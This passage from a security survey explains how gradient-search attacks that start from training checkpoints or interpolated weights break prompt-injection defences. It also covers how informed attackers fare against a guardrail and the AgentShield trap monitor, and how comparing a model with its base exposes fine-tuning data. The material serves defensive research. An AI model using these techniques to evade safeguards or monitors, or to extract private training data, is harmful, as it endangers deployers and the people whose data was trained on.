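(For StruQ on Llama with 500 steps, another table in the paper has 42% instead of 26%.)

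The last two columns use the same search method and number of steps, so the difference between them is a good measure of the checkpoints' value. The checkpoints raised the success rate by between 52 and 76 percentage points against SecAlign. They raised it by only ten points against StruQ on Mistral, because the ordinary search already succeeded 90% of the time.

To test whether any promising start would help as much as a checkpoint, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on SecAlign's Llama model, starting from a suffix that had already worked on a different prompt. With 500 steps, this raised GCG's success rate from 6% to 16%, far below the checkpoint search's 88%. The checkpoint search also worked better with more checkpoints. On 20 prompts, it succeeded every time with 102 checkpoints, half the time with 19 and 20% of the time with five.

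The method also works with BEAST, a search that, unlike GCG, doesn't use gradients. On 20 prompts, BEAST's success rate was zero when it attacked the finished model directly and 80% when it followed the checkpoints. The gain was smaller in a jailbreak trial on a safety-trained Llama model, where the success rate rose from 56% to 68%. The ordinary search in that trial had only 500 steps.

These defences had also looked strong because of a flaw in the original tests. The developers of SecAlign had reported that ordinary GCG succeeded against it 0% of the time on Llama and 1% on Mistral, and against StruQ 4% and 15% of the time. When Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues repeated the 500-step test, every rate was higher, and for StruQ on Mistral it was 88%. They found that the original code had optimised suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another, which in effect simulated an attacker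 who had the wrong template.

### Who could have the checkpoints

Normally only the developer has a model's training checkpoints. A customer of the bicycle shop cannot download them, and a company that releases a defended model usually publishes only the finished weights. If nobody else could use the audit's findings, a developer might reasonably ignore them.

But someone who has both the finished weights and the undefended base can make a substitute. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues drew a straight line between the two sets of weights,

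$$\theta(t) = \theta_{\text{base}} + t\,\big(\theta_{\text{defended}} - \theta_{\text{base}}\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and used 51 points along it in place of checkpoints. The attack on SecAlign's Llama model then succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts, with about 1,200 steps each on average. At three seconds a step, that is roughly an hour per prompt.

This is one of the largest measured gains from knowing a base model. With only the defended model's weights, ordinary GCG reached a 12% success rate, even with the larger budget. Adding the base model's weights raised the rate to about 90%, though on a smaller set of prompts. By comparison, when Tan and colleagues used GCG to attack fine-tuned models from outside, preparing on the right base added about 12 points. However, the attack that uses both sets of weights requires much more access, because it works only if the defended model's weights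 are public.

Attackers can also make their own checkpoints by training a similar model. The code and data for StruQ and SecAlign are public, and Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues used them to train the models they tested, then looked for one suffix that would work on many prompts. This is closer to what somebody planting a review needs, since they can't see the system prompt or the customer's question. A suffix prepared on ten prompts against their SecAlign version of Llama 3 worked on 75.3% of 198 new prompts of the same kind and 40.0% of 500 prompts from a different collection. Ordinary GCG found no suffix that worked on any of these prompts.

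The same suffix succeeded on 63.9% of prompts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta had released separately. That model starts from Llama 3.1 and uses the newer version of the defence, so the attacker's base model and training run were similar to the target's but not the same. Knowing the model family was enough here, but suffixes prepared on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

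The bicycle shop's exposure therefore depends on where its defence came from. If it deployed Meta's defended model unchanged, an attacker could download that model and its base. If it trained the defence itself and kept the weights private, the attacker would have to develop attacks on a similar model and rely on them transferring, and the shop's own fine-tuning might reduce that transfer further.

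A developer who runs the audit can use the results to train the model further. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues trained SecAlign's Llama model on 30 prompts with suffixes from the checkpoint search, and the success rate of the same attack on 20 other prompts fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG reduced the success rate only to 85%. All the prompts used the same planted instruction, so the improvement might not extend to other instructions.

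### Telling attackers about a guardrail

Uber has tested a guardrail against attackers given progressively more information about it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail, which checks messages to and from the company's customer-facing agents. Each agent has a written list of allowed *intents*, the kinds of request it exists to handle. A language model compares every message with the list and answers "allow" or "block".

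The attacker here is the user. Pal and colleagues used six recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, to write the attacks, and gave them several turns to retry after a failure. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacking models had a description of the system's general architecture. At the next, they had the name of the exact model behind the guardrail and the structure of its prompt. At the highest, they had the list of allowed intents word for word.

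The list helped attackers most. Even when they had it, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker model and at least 90% in all other cases. Once attackers knew there was a guardrail, knowing the exact model gave them no further advantage.

The list is the most useful thing to have, probably because it describes the boundary the guardrail is meant to enforce. Pal and colleagues consider a leak of the full list unlikely, but an attacker could probably guess much of it. An agent for booking rides, for example, must allow questions about rides. When Zang and colleagues attacked the data behind an agent's tools, invented descriptions of the other tools gave most of the benefit of the real ones. Pal and colleagues didn't test attackers with a guessed list.

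The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper describes this experiment in a single paragraph, gives no success rates for each level, and has no single rate for uninformed attacks to compare with. The same classifier missed 3% of the hostile messages in Uber's own benchmark, but 15% of a general set of hostile requests when Uber tested it on one of its production agents. The worst result with the full list, where just under 15% of attacks got through, is within the range that different test messages can produce.

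Pal and colleagues don't specify whether the 85% refers to single messages or to whole attacks, including every retry. If it refers to single messages and each has an independent 15% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends ten has about an 80% chance that at least one does. The guardrail is much stronger if the figure refers to whole attacks.

The attacking models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, because their developers had trained them not to help with this kind of work. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this as a notable limitation. A person or a model without that training would have used the information every time.

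### Telling attackers about traps

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) works at a later stage, when an agent is about to act. It is designed to detect when the agent has obeyed a planted instruction, rather than to stop the agent from reading one. It adds fake tools and fake passwords that no legitimate task would use. It also checks the values in each tool call, such as an account number, against a list of approved ones. A call raises an alarm if it uses a fake tool or contains a fake password or an unapproved value.

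To test the system against informed attackers, they prepared 48 attacks at three levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker knew only that some defence existed. At the middle one, the attacker knew the names of the fake tools, and at the highest, how all three layers worked. Rassul and Rashid ran each attack in three languages, three times over, on four models. That makes 1,728 runs, though their results add up to 1,722:

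| Model | Runs | Attacks that succeeded | Successes that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 2 |

Rassul and Rashid's claim that no attack on commercial models evaded AgentShield rests on 43 successful runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. They put the number of attempts at 1,728, but only 858 of the runs were on the two commercial models, and no attack succeeded on the other one, GPT-5-mini, so AgentShield had nothing to catch there. Even if the 43 successes were independent, catching all of them would only be good evidence that the true miss rate is below about 7%. They weren't independent, because each attack ran nine times on each model, and as few as five of the 48 attacks could account for all 43.

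On the open-weight models, seven of 41 successful attacks raised no alarm. Rassul and Rashid trace all seven to two fixable gaps in the checks on values. One gap arose because Llama tends to write account numbers with extra spaces, so knowledge of the defence may have contributed little to the attacks that got through it.

The paper doesn't report separate results for the three levels, so it can't show how much each kind of knowledge helped the attacks. Some of the attacks also seem to have used that knowledge poorly. For example, the published attack for the lowest level includes an instruction for the agent to call one of the fake tools by name, and calling a fake tool sets off the alarm.

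On GPT-4o-mini, informed attacks evaded AgentShield less often than uninformed ones. AgentShield missed none of the 43 successful informed attacks, but it missed 12 of 129 successful attacks in the main test, which used attacks not designed to avoid the traps. This suggests that the 48 informed attacks weren't a harder test, though it doesn't mean that knowledge was a handicap, because the two sets of attacks had different goals. The counts of successful attacks are also uncertain. For GPT-5-mini, Rassul and Rashid report 125 successful attacks in the main test but none in another set of 512 runs without AgentShield, perhaps because they defined success differently.

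### Prepared attacks and attacks that search

A set of 48 prepared attacks can reveal a weakness, as it did on the open-weight models. If all 48 fail, that shows only that the people who wrote them didn't think of an attack that worked. A search can try thousands of variations and keep whichever ones bring it closer to success, including some that no person would write. If the evaluation of SecAlign on Llama had stopped after 500 steps of ordinary GCG, the 6% attack success rate would have looked like good evidence of safety.

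Rassul and Rashid argue that gradient attacks don't apply to AgentShield, because it watches tool calls rather than the model's internal states. But a tool call is text that the model writes, and an attacker can search for an input that makes the model write a particular text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used GCG this way to make agents carry out an attacker's task. PISmith attacks a model without needing its gradients. Rassul and Rashid do plan to test attacks optimised by reinforcement learning.

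Uber's attackers were somewhere in between, since they could see that a message had failed and write another. But Pal and colleagues don't describe any of them practising on a copy of the guardrail. Anyone can download the guardrail's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and knowing its name could help an attacker who did so a great deal. The finding that the exact model didn't matter therefore applies to attackers who know the name and do nothing more with it. The checkpoints helped because GCG could use them directly as starting points.

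Pal and colleagues also tested their own defences, as did Rassul and Rashid, so both teams had less reason than an outsider to keep looking for weaknesses after the first attacks failed. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because their method looks better the more defences it breaks. Outside testers with the same inside information could check both kinds of claim.

How much an attacker gains by knowing a defence also depends on what the defence relies on. SecAlign relies on behaviour that a model learned from examples, and an attacker can search for inputs where that behaviour fails. Uber's guardrail is also a trained model, but it blocks anything outside the agent's purpose, so an attacker gains little from inventing a new type of attack.

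Knowing how AgentShield works should help an attacker evade some of its parts more than others. An attacker who knows the name of a fake tool can avoid asking for it, although agents in the adaptive tests still called the fake tools 87 times. The list of approved values is harder to evade. If the attacker wants the shop's assistant to send a refund to a new account, the account number has to appear in the tool call, even if the attacker knows it will be checked. As Rassul and Rashid acknowledge, the list gives no protection when an attacker can achieve the goal with approved tools and values. An instruction to refund the wrong customer might be one such attack.

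## Comparing a model with its base to expose fine-tuning data

Knowing the base model can also help someone learn what data a company used to train its assistant. The bicycle shop's support conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, and fine-tuning changed the base model's weights to make those conversations more likely. An attacker who can compare the two models can look for texts whose probability rose by an unusually large amount.

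### Why a low loss is misleading

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually set it up as a game in which a referee picks either a text from the training set (a member) or a similar text that was left out (a non-member), and the attacker queries the model to decide which it is. The attacker already has the text and learns only whether the model was trained on it, but that fact can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model on the records of patients with one illness, learning that a person's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

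The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model finds the text likely, and guesses "member" if the loss is low enough. This goes wrong because common text is easy for any model. The remedy is to subtract what the base model already knew:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here are two invented sentences with invented values. The first was never in the shop's data and the second was:

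| Sentence | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | −9 | −8 | −1 |
| Someone stole Ms Varga's red tandem outside Pier 9. | −38 | −58 | 20 |

The loss is the log-probability without its minus sign, so an attacker who used only the loss would pick the fox (9 against 38) and be wrong. The base model shows that the fox was just as easy before fine-tuning, while the sentence about Ms Varga became nearly 500 million times as likely. (Researchers often divide by the number of tokens, so that long texts don't get extreme scores merely for being long.)

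Researchers compare attacks by two measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack flags when it also flags, for example, 1% of non-members. The second matters more when members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate texts, of which 100 are members. An attack that flags half the members at a 1% false positive rate flags 50 members and 99 non-members, so about two thirds of the texts it flags are non-members.

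### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the target's probabilities for a text they choose, or an estimate of those probabilities. Some interfaces expose the probabilities directly. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini, Grok and self-hosted models among the systems that return token probabilities. An estimate can come from training losses, such as those Labunets and colleagues got from a fine-tuning service.

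The attacker also needs the right base, which they may have to identify by fingerprinting. A ready-made base saves a lot of work because the best membership attacks typically require training many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on over 20 billion tokens for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Someone attacking the shop can instead download a usable reference model for free.

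### From model updates to self-prompting

The idea of comparing two versions of a language model is older than today's chatbots. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, studied an attacker who can query a model $M$ and an updated version $M'$, and who wants to recover the text added in between. One of their scenarios was a company that fine-tunes a public model on its own emails. They gave each sequence of tokens a *differential score*, the total rise in the probabilities of its tokens:

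$$DS(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ M'(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - M(t_i \mid t_{<i}) \Big]$$

An attacker who can compare the original and updated models doesn't need a candidate text. A search can build sequences one token at a time, keeping those that score highest in the comparison. In one test, researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with newsgroup messages about the Middle East added. Given the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, though the phrase appeared only six times in the messages. A search using only the updated model didn't find it among the top 10,000 results.

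If a company deletes a customer's data and releases a retrained model, anyone who kept the old version can use the same comparison to search for the deleted data.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues left membership inference for later work. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, framed it as a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable a text is under the target than under a reference model. The logarithm of that ratio is the score above. They studied masked language models, which fill in missing words and don't directly give a probability for a whole text, so they had to adapt the test.

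Using the base as the reference can give a high score to a sentence that was never in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a customer of another shop wrote, "Where is my refund? I returned the helmet on Monday." The base gives this sentence a log-probability of −45 and the shop's assistant gives it −24, because the assistant learned how customers write during fine-tuning. The score is 21, higher than Ms Varga's. Using a reference model trained on other shops' support conversations would remove most of that difference, because it would have learned the same style, but companies rarely publish such conversations.

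Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* by generating the data with the target model. They gave it short openings from public texts, collected 10,000 continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. The copy picks up the style of the private data without being trained on the records themselves. Using only 1,000 queries worked about as well.

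The full attack, SPV-MIA, also checks whether the text is more probable than slightly reworded versions of itself, but most of the gain came from the new reference. On a LLaMA model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the self-prompted reference alone gave an AUC of 0.913. Using the base model as the reference gave 0.709, and using one trained on similar public data gave 0.748.

### What the base adds in newer tests

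Two later papers repeated the comparison on other models. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used three older models with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members per dataset. Lu and colleagues used a Llama 3.2 chat model with three billion parameters. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would score 1%. The first six rows are averages over each paper's models:

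| Fine-tuning data | Paper | No reference (loss) | True base | Similar-data reference | SPV-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Fu, Liu and colleagues | 1.2% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 61.1% |
| Wikipedia | Ilić and colleagues | 2.5% | 3.5% | – | 9.3% |
| AG News | Fu, Liu and colleagues | 1.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 38.7% |
| AG News | Ilić and colleagues | 1.9% | 3.0% | – | 18.5% |
| XSum (news) | Fu, Liu and colleagues | 1.2% | 11.4% | 15.8% | 40.9% |
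| XSum (news) | Ilić and colleagues | 3.1% | 8.8% | – | 14.1% |
| Patients' questions to doctors | Lu and colleagues | 4.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Medical instructions | Lu and colleagues | 26.6% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 48.6% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | Lu and colleagues | 8.8% | 35.4% | 38.8% | 60.2% |

Using the base as a reference helped the attack on Wikipedia and news but made it worse on both medical datasets. Doctors' answers may follow a pattern that fine-tuning teaches quickly, which would raise the scores of non-members too, as with the helmet sentence. This can't fully explain the result, because a reference trained on similar data did even worse on the patients' questions.

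SPV-MIA did much better in tests by its creators, Fu, Liu and colleagues, than in tests by Ilić and colleagues. Its creators fine-tuned their models for ten passes through the data rather than three, so those models had more chances to memorise each text. The two groups also used different models.

Ilić and colleagues also found a much better way to use the base. Where the fine-tuned model's first choice for the next token is correct, the base usually gives that token a high probability as well, so the comparison reveals little. Training pushes hardest on the tokens a model gets wrong. If $\delta_t$ is the rise in the log-probability of the $t$-th token from base to fine-tuned model, their attack, EZ-MIA, looks only at the set $E$ of positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice is still wrong, and divides the total rise by the total fall:

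$$EZ(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in E} \max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t \in E} \max(-\delta_t, 0)}$$

It identified an average of 28.8% of members on Wikipedia, 42.9% on AG News and 40.0% on XSum across the same three models. With the same access, the ordinary base comparison identified between 3.0% and 8.8%.

They also tried EZ-MIA with the wrong reference, in a smaller test on GPT-2-XL with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

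| Reference | AUC |
|---|---|
| True base | 0.895 |
| True base, fine-tuned on self-prompted text | 0.891 |
| True base, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative | 0.789 |
| Random weights | 0.591 |

Random weights are about as close to having no reference as this method allows. Measured against that baseline, a relative of the base provided roughly two thirds of the benefit of the base itself. An unrelated model might provide less, and if it used a different tokenizer, the attacker couldn't compare the two models token by token.

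Some attacks don't need the base model. Lu and colleagues observed that a model has little left to learn from a text it has already trained on. They put a partly masked or reworded copy of the answer before the text and measure how much this raises the text's probability. A large increase suggests a non-member. On the patients' questions, this method identified 17.2% of members, far more than any of the attacks that used a reference model. On the other two datasets, it identified 32.6% and 51.8%, less than SPV-MIA.

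### Reading the subject from activations

An attacker who has the weights of both models can compare their hidden states, also called activations, as well as their probabilities. They can feed the same text to both models and subtract the base's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each layer. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the fine-tuning.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that after narrow fine-tuning, which is training on a single subject, the differences between the model's activations and its base's reveal that subject. Unlike membership inference, this attack concerns the dataset as a whole and requires no candidate text. It works only if the company has released the fine-tuned weights. A customer of the shop who sees only the assistant's answers can't use it, and even with the weights would learn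 only that the shop trained on conversations about bicycles. The leak would do more harm to a company that released a model trained on documents about an unannounced product.

### Whether the tests measure membership

A membership test can appear to succeed without detecting memorisation. If all the members date from before 2024 and all the non-members from after it, an attack can separate them by the events they mention, and a difference in style would have the same effect. According to Ilić and colleagues, such differences often explain apparent success against the original training data of large models, where attacks otherwise tend to fail because the models are trained on so much text, and on each piece so few times.

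The fine-tuning experiments avoid the problem by drawing members and non-members from the same collection. Lu and colleagues also checked for it by training a classifier to separate the two groups from their words alone. Its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, so it could barely distinguish them, if at all.

A real attacker would also have difficulty setting a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, because this requires texts that resemble the private data and that the attacker knows are not in it. Fu, Liu and colleagues had 1,000 of these non-member texts, so ten texts determined their 1% threshold.

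Success on news articles may also be a poor guide to how well the attack would work against the shop. In these papers, the data most similar to customer support conversations is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. On four models fine-tuned on it, including one with 14 billion parameters, EZ-MIA identified only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUC was between 0.72 and 0.89, so it ranked the emails fairly well but could rarely identify a member with confidence. In another test, short texts caused many of its errors. The non-members it wrongly flagged as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members overall, and most support messages are shorter than 94 tokens.

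But the shop has only a few thousand conversations, and small datasets leak more. When Ilić and colleagues increased the number of training texts from 10,000 to 250,000, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724.

### Protecting the data

*Differentially private* training limits how much any single example can affect the model. At each step, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. If $F$ is the training procedure, and $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, then for any set $O$ of possible models

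$$\Pr[F(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[F(D') \in O] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection. Fu, Liu and colleagues measured both the protection and the cost on LLaMA. They give the cost as *perplexity*, a measure of how much new text surprises the model, with lower being better:

| $\varepsilon$ | SPV-MIA's average AUC | Perplexity: Wikipedia | AG News | XSum |
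|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.930 | 7.43 | 9.13 | 7.65 |
| 60 | 0.865 | 7.76 | 9.32 | 7.98 |
| 15 | 0.774 | 8.45 | 10.84 | 8.89 |

At $\varepsilon = 15$, perplexity rose by 14% to 19% and the attack still worked. The formal guarantee is also very weak at that level, since $e^{15}$ is over three million, so the protection seen in the experiment is not mathematically guaranteed. Stronger privacy can reduce performance much more. In Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' test at $\varepsilon = 5$, a small model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 11.89%. That model learned everything through private training, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with what its base has already learned.

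LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, may protect the data as a side effect. Ilić and colleagues found that EZ-MIA identified 99.0% of members on a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model and 17.6% on one adapted with LoRA. They don't report whether the two models had learned the task equally well, so the LoRA model may have leaked less because it learned less. In Fu, Liu and colleagues' tests, most models used LoRA but trained for longer, and SPV-MIA identified between 35% and 64% of members on those models.

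Developers can also keep training the model on public data after the private data and release only the final version. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did this, the differential score of a planted phrase dropped from 3.27 to 0.26. They don't report how much of the useful training the extra stage erased.

The shop could also withhold token probabilities, which wouldn't make the answers worse but would inconvenience programmers who use the probabilities. It could instead show probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the fewer tokens the updated model showed, the less of the private text their search recovered.

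Showing only a short list of likely tokens may be less effective against EZ-MIA, which uses the positions where the model's first choice is wrong. In Ilić and colleagues' test on GPT-2-XL, the first choice was wrong at 50.6% of positions, but the correct token was outside the top ten at only 18.6%. An interface that showed the top ten tokens and their probabilities for each position of a submitted text would therefore still reveal the correct token's probability at nearly two thirds of the positions the attack uses.

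## What secrecy about a system protects and what it costs

The bicycle shop's engineers could make an attack harder to prepare by leaving the base model's name out of their blog posts, hiding the system prompt from customers and saying nothing about the guardrail. Designers of military ciphers argued about this kind of secrecy in the nineteenth century, and security specialists have mostly concluded that a system's security shouldn't depend on it.

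### The principle of open design

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a cipher that an army would use for a long time. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that its users must be able to change the key whenever they liked. The key is a short secret, such as a word, that determines how the cipher scrambles a message.

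Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines that people need to use the cipher. Too many people in an army handle these for them to stay secret, and the enemy might capture some in any battle. Losing a codebook that has to be secret exposes everyone who uses it, whereas the army can choose a new key if only the key has to be secret.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and called it *open design*. They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it suits their needs. They also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

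According to a footnote in the same paper, some specialists, especially those used to military security, accepted that a mechanism shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance but still wanted to hide its design. They thought secrecy would make a break-in harder and, above all, more likely to be detected.

### A model has no key

If a thief steals the shop's password for its payment provider, the engineers can make it useless by changing it, but they have no equally simple fix for a jailbreak of the shop's assistant. They can train the model further, add a filter or move to another base model, but each takes work and may leave related jailbreaks in place. The base model's developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

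PGP-Guard uses a secret key, but changing the key would require fine-tuning the model again. Other parts of a deployed system are easier to change, so they come closer to Kerckhoffs' idea. For example, if attackers learned the names of AgentShield's fake tools, the deployer could rename them.

Secrecy about a model's weaknesses mostly delays attackers. Kerckhoffs discussed whether delay is enough for military ciphers. Some officers argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay important for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key.

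The second objection applies to language models too, because an attacker who has found a jailbreak can reuse it and share it. But unlike an army waiting for a cipher to be broken, a developer can use the delay that secrecy provides to find and repair the weakness first, though the delay helps little if nobody on the developer's side is looking for weaknesses.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applied Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning and concluded that keeping a design secret does little to help a defender. An insider may leak the model, or someone may extract it from a device. An attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute model, since different models often make the same mistakes. The shop's attacker can download the base model instead of building a substitute.

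### What an attacker loses

Withholding details can force an attacker to send more requests, and each request is a chance to get caught. Suppose that monitoring catches each suspicious request with probability $r$, independently of the others, and the attack needs $n$ of them. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If each request independently has a 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker who needs 50 requests has a 61% chance of escaping notice, and one who needs 500 has about a 0.7% chance. Without monitoring, the extra 450 requests would only take more time and money. An attacker who practises on a downloaded copy avoids most of this risk, so hiding the guardrail's rules protects the shop less if the attacker has a good surrogate.

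The most direct measurement of what disclosure costs a defender comes from image recognition. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attacks that alter a picture slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The defender uses either an ordinary model or one that somebody has hardened against such attacks. The attacker prepares the picture on a surrogate, which can also be ordinary or hardened. In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, attackers generally did better when their surrogate matched the target in this respect. For one of the attacks, these are the shares of pictures from the ImageNet collection that the target got wrong:

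| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces a hardened model should expect the attacker to use a hardened surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by sometimes using the ordinary model. The best probability $p$ of doing so makes the two surrogates equally effective:

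$$58.16p + 30.01(1-p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1-p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each attack, using two image datasets. Announcing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 percentage points.

The value of secrecy depends on how much better attackers do when told a fact than when they have to guess it. This difference is small because attackers can guess well. In the example, an attacker who knows nothing about the defender's choice should use a hardened surrogate about 95% of the time.

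The defender in this example could publish the probability of 21.5% and lose nothing, because both surrogates work equally well at that probability. Only the model in use at any moment has to stay secret. It is a key in Kerckhoffs' sense because the defender can change it at will.

These results concern image models and the disclosure of a single fact. Other facts are harder to guess and more useful to an attacker. In Chang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the attacker's success rate was about 24 points higher with the target's chat template than with a wrong one. A developer who keeps its template private may therefore gain more than these defenders did.

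### What everyone else loses

Attackers can find out many things a company doesn't publish. LLMmap often identifies a model from its answers to eight questions, and Labunets and colleagues worked out most of an undocumented loss calculation from the numbers Google's service returned. A customer choosing between two assistants is unlikely to make that much effort.

Companies often hinder honest researchers who look for weaknesses in AI tools, partly through terms of service that criminals can ignore. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the terms of many prominent tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find weaknesses, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings.

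Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turn this concern into a mathematical model. Each hacker in it chooses a system to examine and tries to be the first to find a flaw. Honest hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, while criminals exploit or sell them. The chance that hacker $i$ gets there first depends on everyone's skill:

$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

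where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill, $w$ is a function that rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone examining the same system. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs something.

Suppose a flaw is worth 20 to an honest researcher, mostly in reputation, and 100 to a criminal. If each has a one-in-five chance of finding it first, the researcher can expect to gain 4 and the criminal 20, so both will examine an open system. If examining a closed system takes effort worth 10, only the criminal will bother, and the researcher who would have reported the flaw won't look for it.

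A closed system could still be safer if the effort of examining it kept everybody away. Park and Park argue that this soon becomes unlikely as the number of hackers grows. If hackers choose systems independently and an average of five choose a given system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%. With enough hackers, someone honest is always more likely to find the flaws first in an open system than in a closed one.

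The result depends on the assumptions that honest hackers and criminals are equally skilled and that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems for free. Park and Park acknowledge that the proof doesn't immediately carry over if even open systems cost everyone a little to examine. They know of no rigorous empirical test of the question, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if it had been open. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper with Hall and Mundahl, so the two papers aren't independent.

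When applied to language models, the argument for openness is weakest in assuming that reported flaws get fixed. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because weaknesses in AI, as in biology, are hard to repair. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak for a popular base model, the developer may train the next version to resist it, but a shop that uses the old version may keep running it for years. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for publishing a system's design than for publishing a working attack.

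According to Hall and colleagues, another difference is that developers often train or filter models by a numerical score, which people can learn to satisfy without serving its purpose. If the shop's guardrail blocks messages that score above 0.8 for hostility, an attacker who knows this can reword a message until it scores 0.79. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security, where publishing how a defense works shouldn't weaken it.

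*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers publish a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but share attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways around safeguards only through trusted channels. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues for publishing *threat models*, which list the attacks a system is meant to withstand. It concedes that such a list may reveal assumptions that an attacker will try to violate, but suggests that if publishing feels dangerous, the developer should ask whether the danger comes from a flaw that needs fixing.

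### Testers with inside information

Some AI companies already have a trusted channel to two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described what they had given these testers, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

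| Type of information | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to both bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Early versions of its classifiers |
| Less protected models | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Rules | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests |
| Signals from the safeguards | The monitoring models' written reasoning | Classifier scores |
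| Other help | Some mitigations and account bans switched off | Architecture details and known vulnerabilities |

UK AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product, its policy enforcement and how it trains its classifiers. Anthropic patched several weaknesses in its classifiers. It also restructured its safeguards after one finding, a universal jailbreak (a method that works for many different requests), because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

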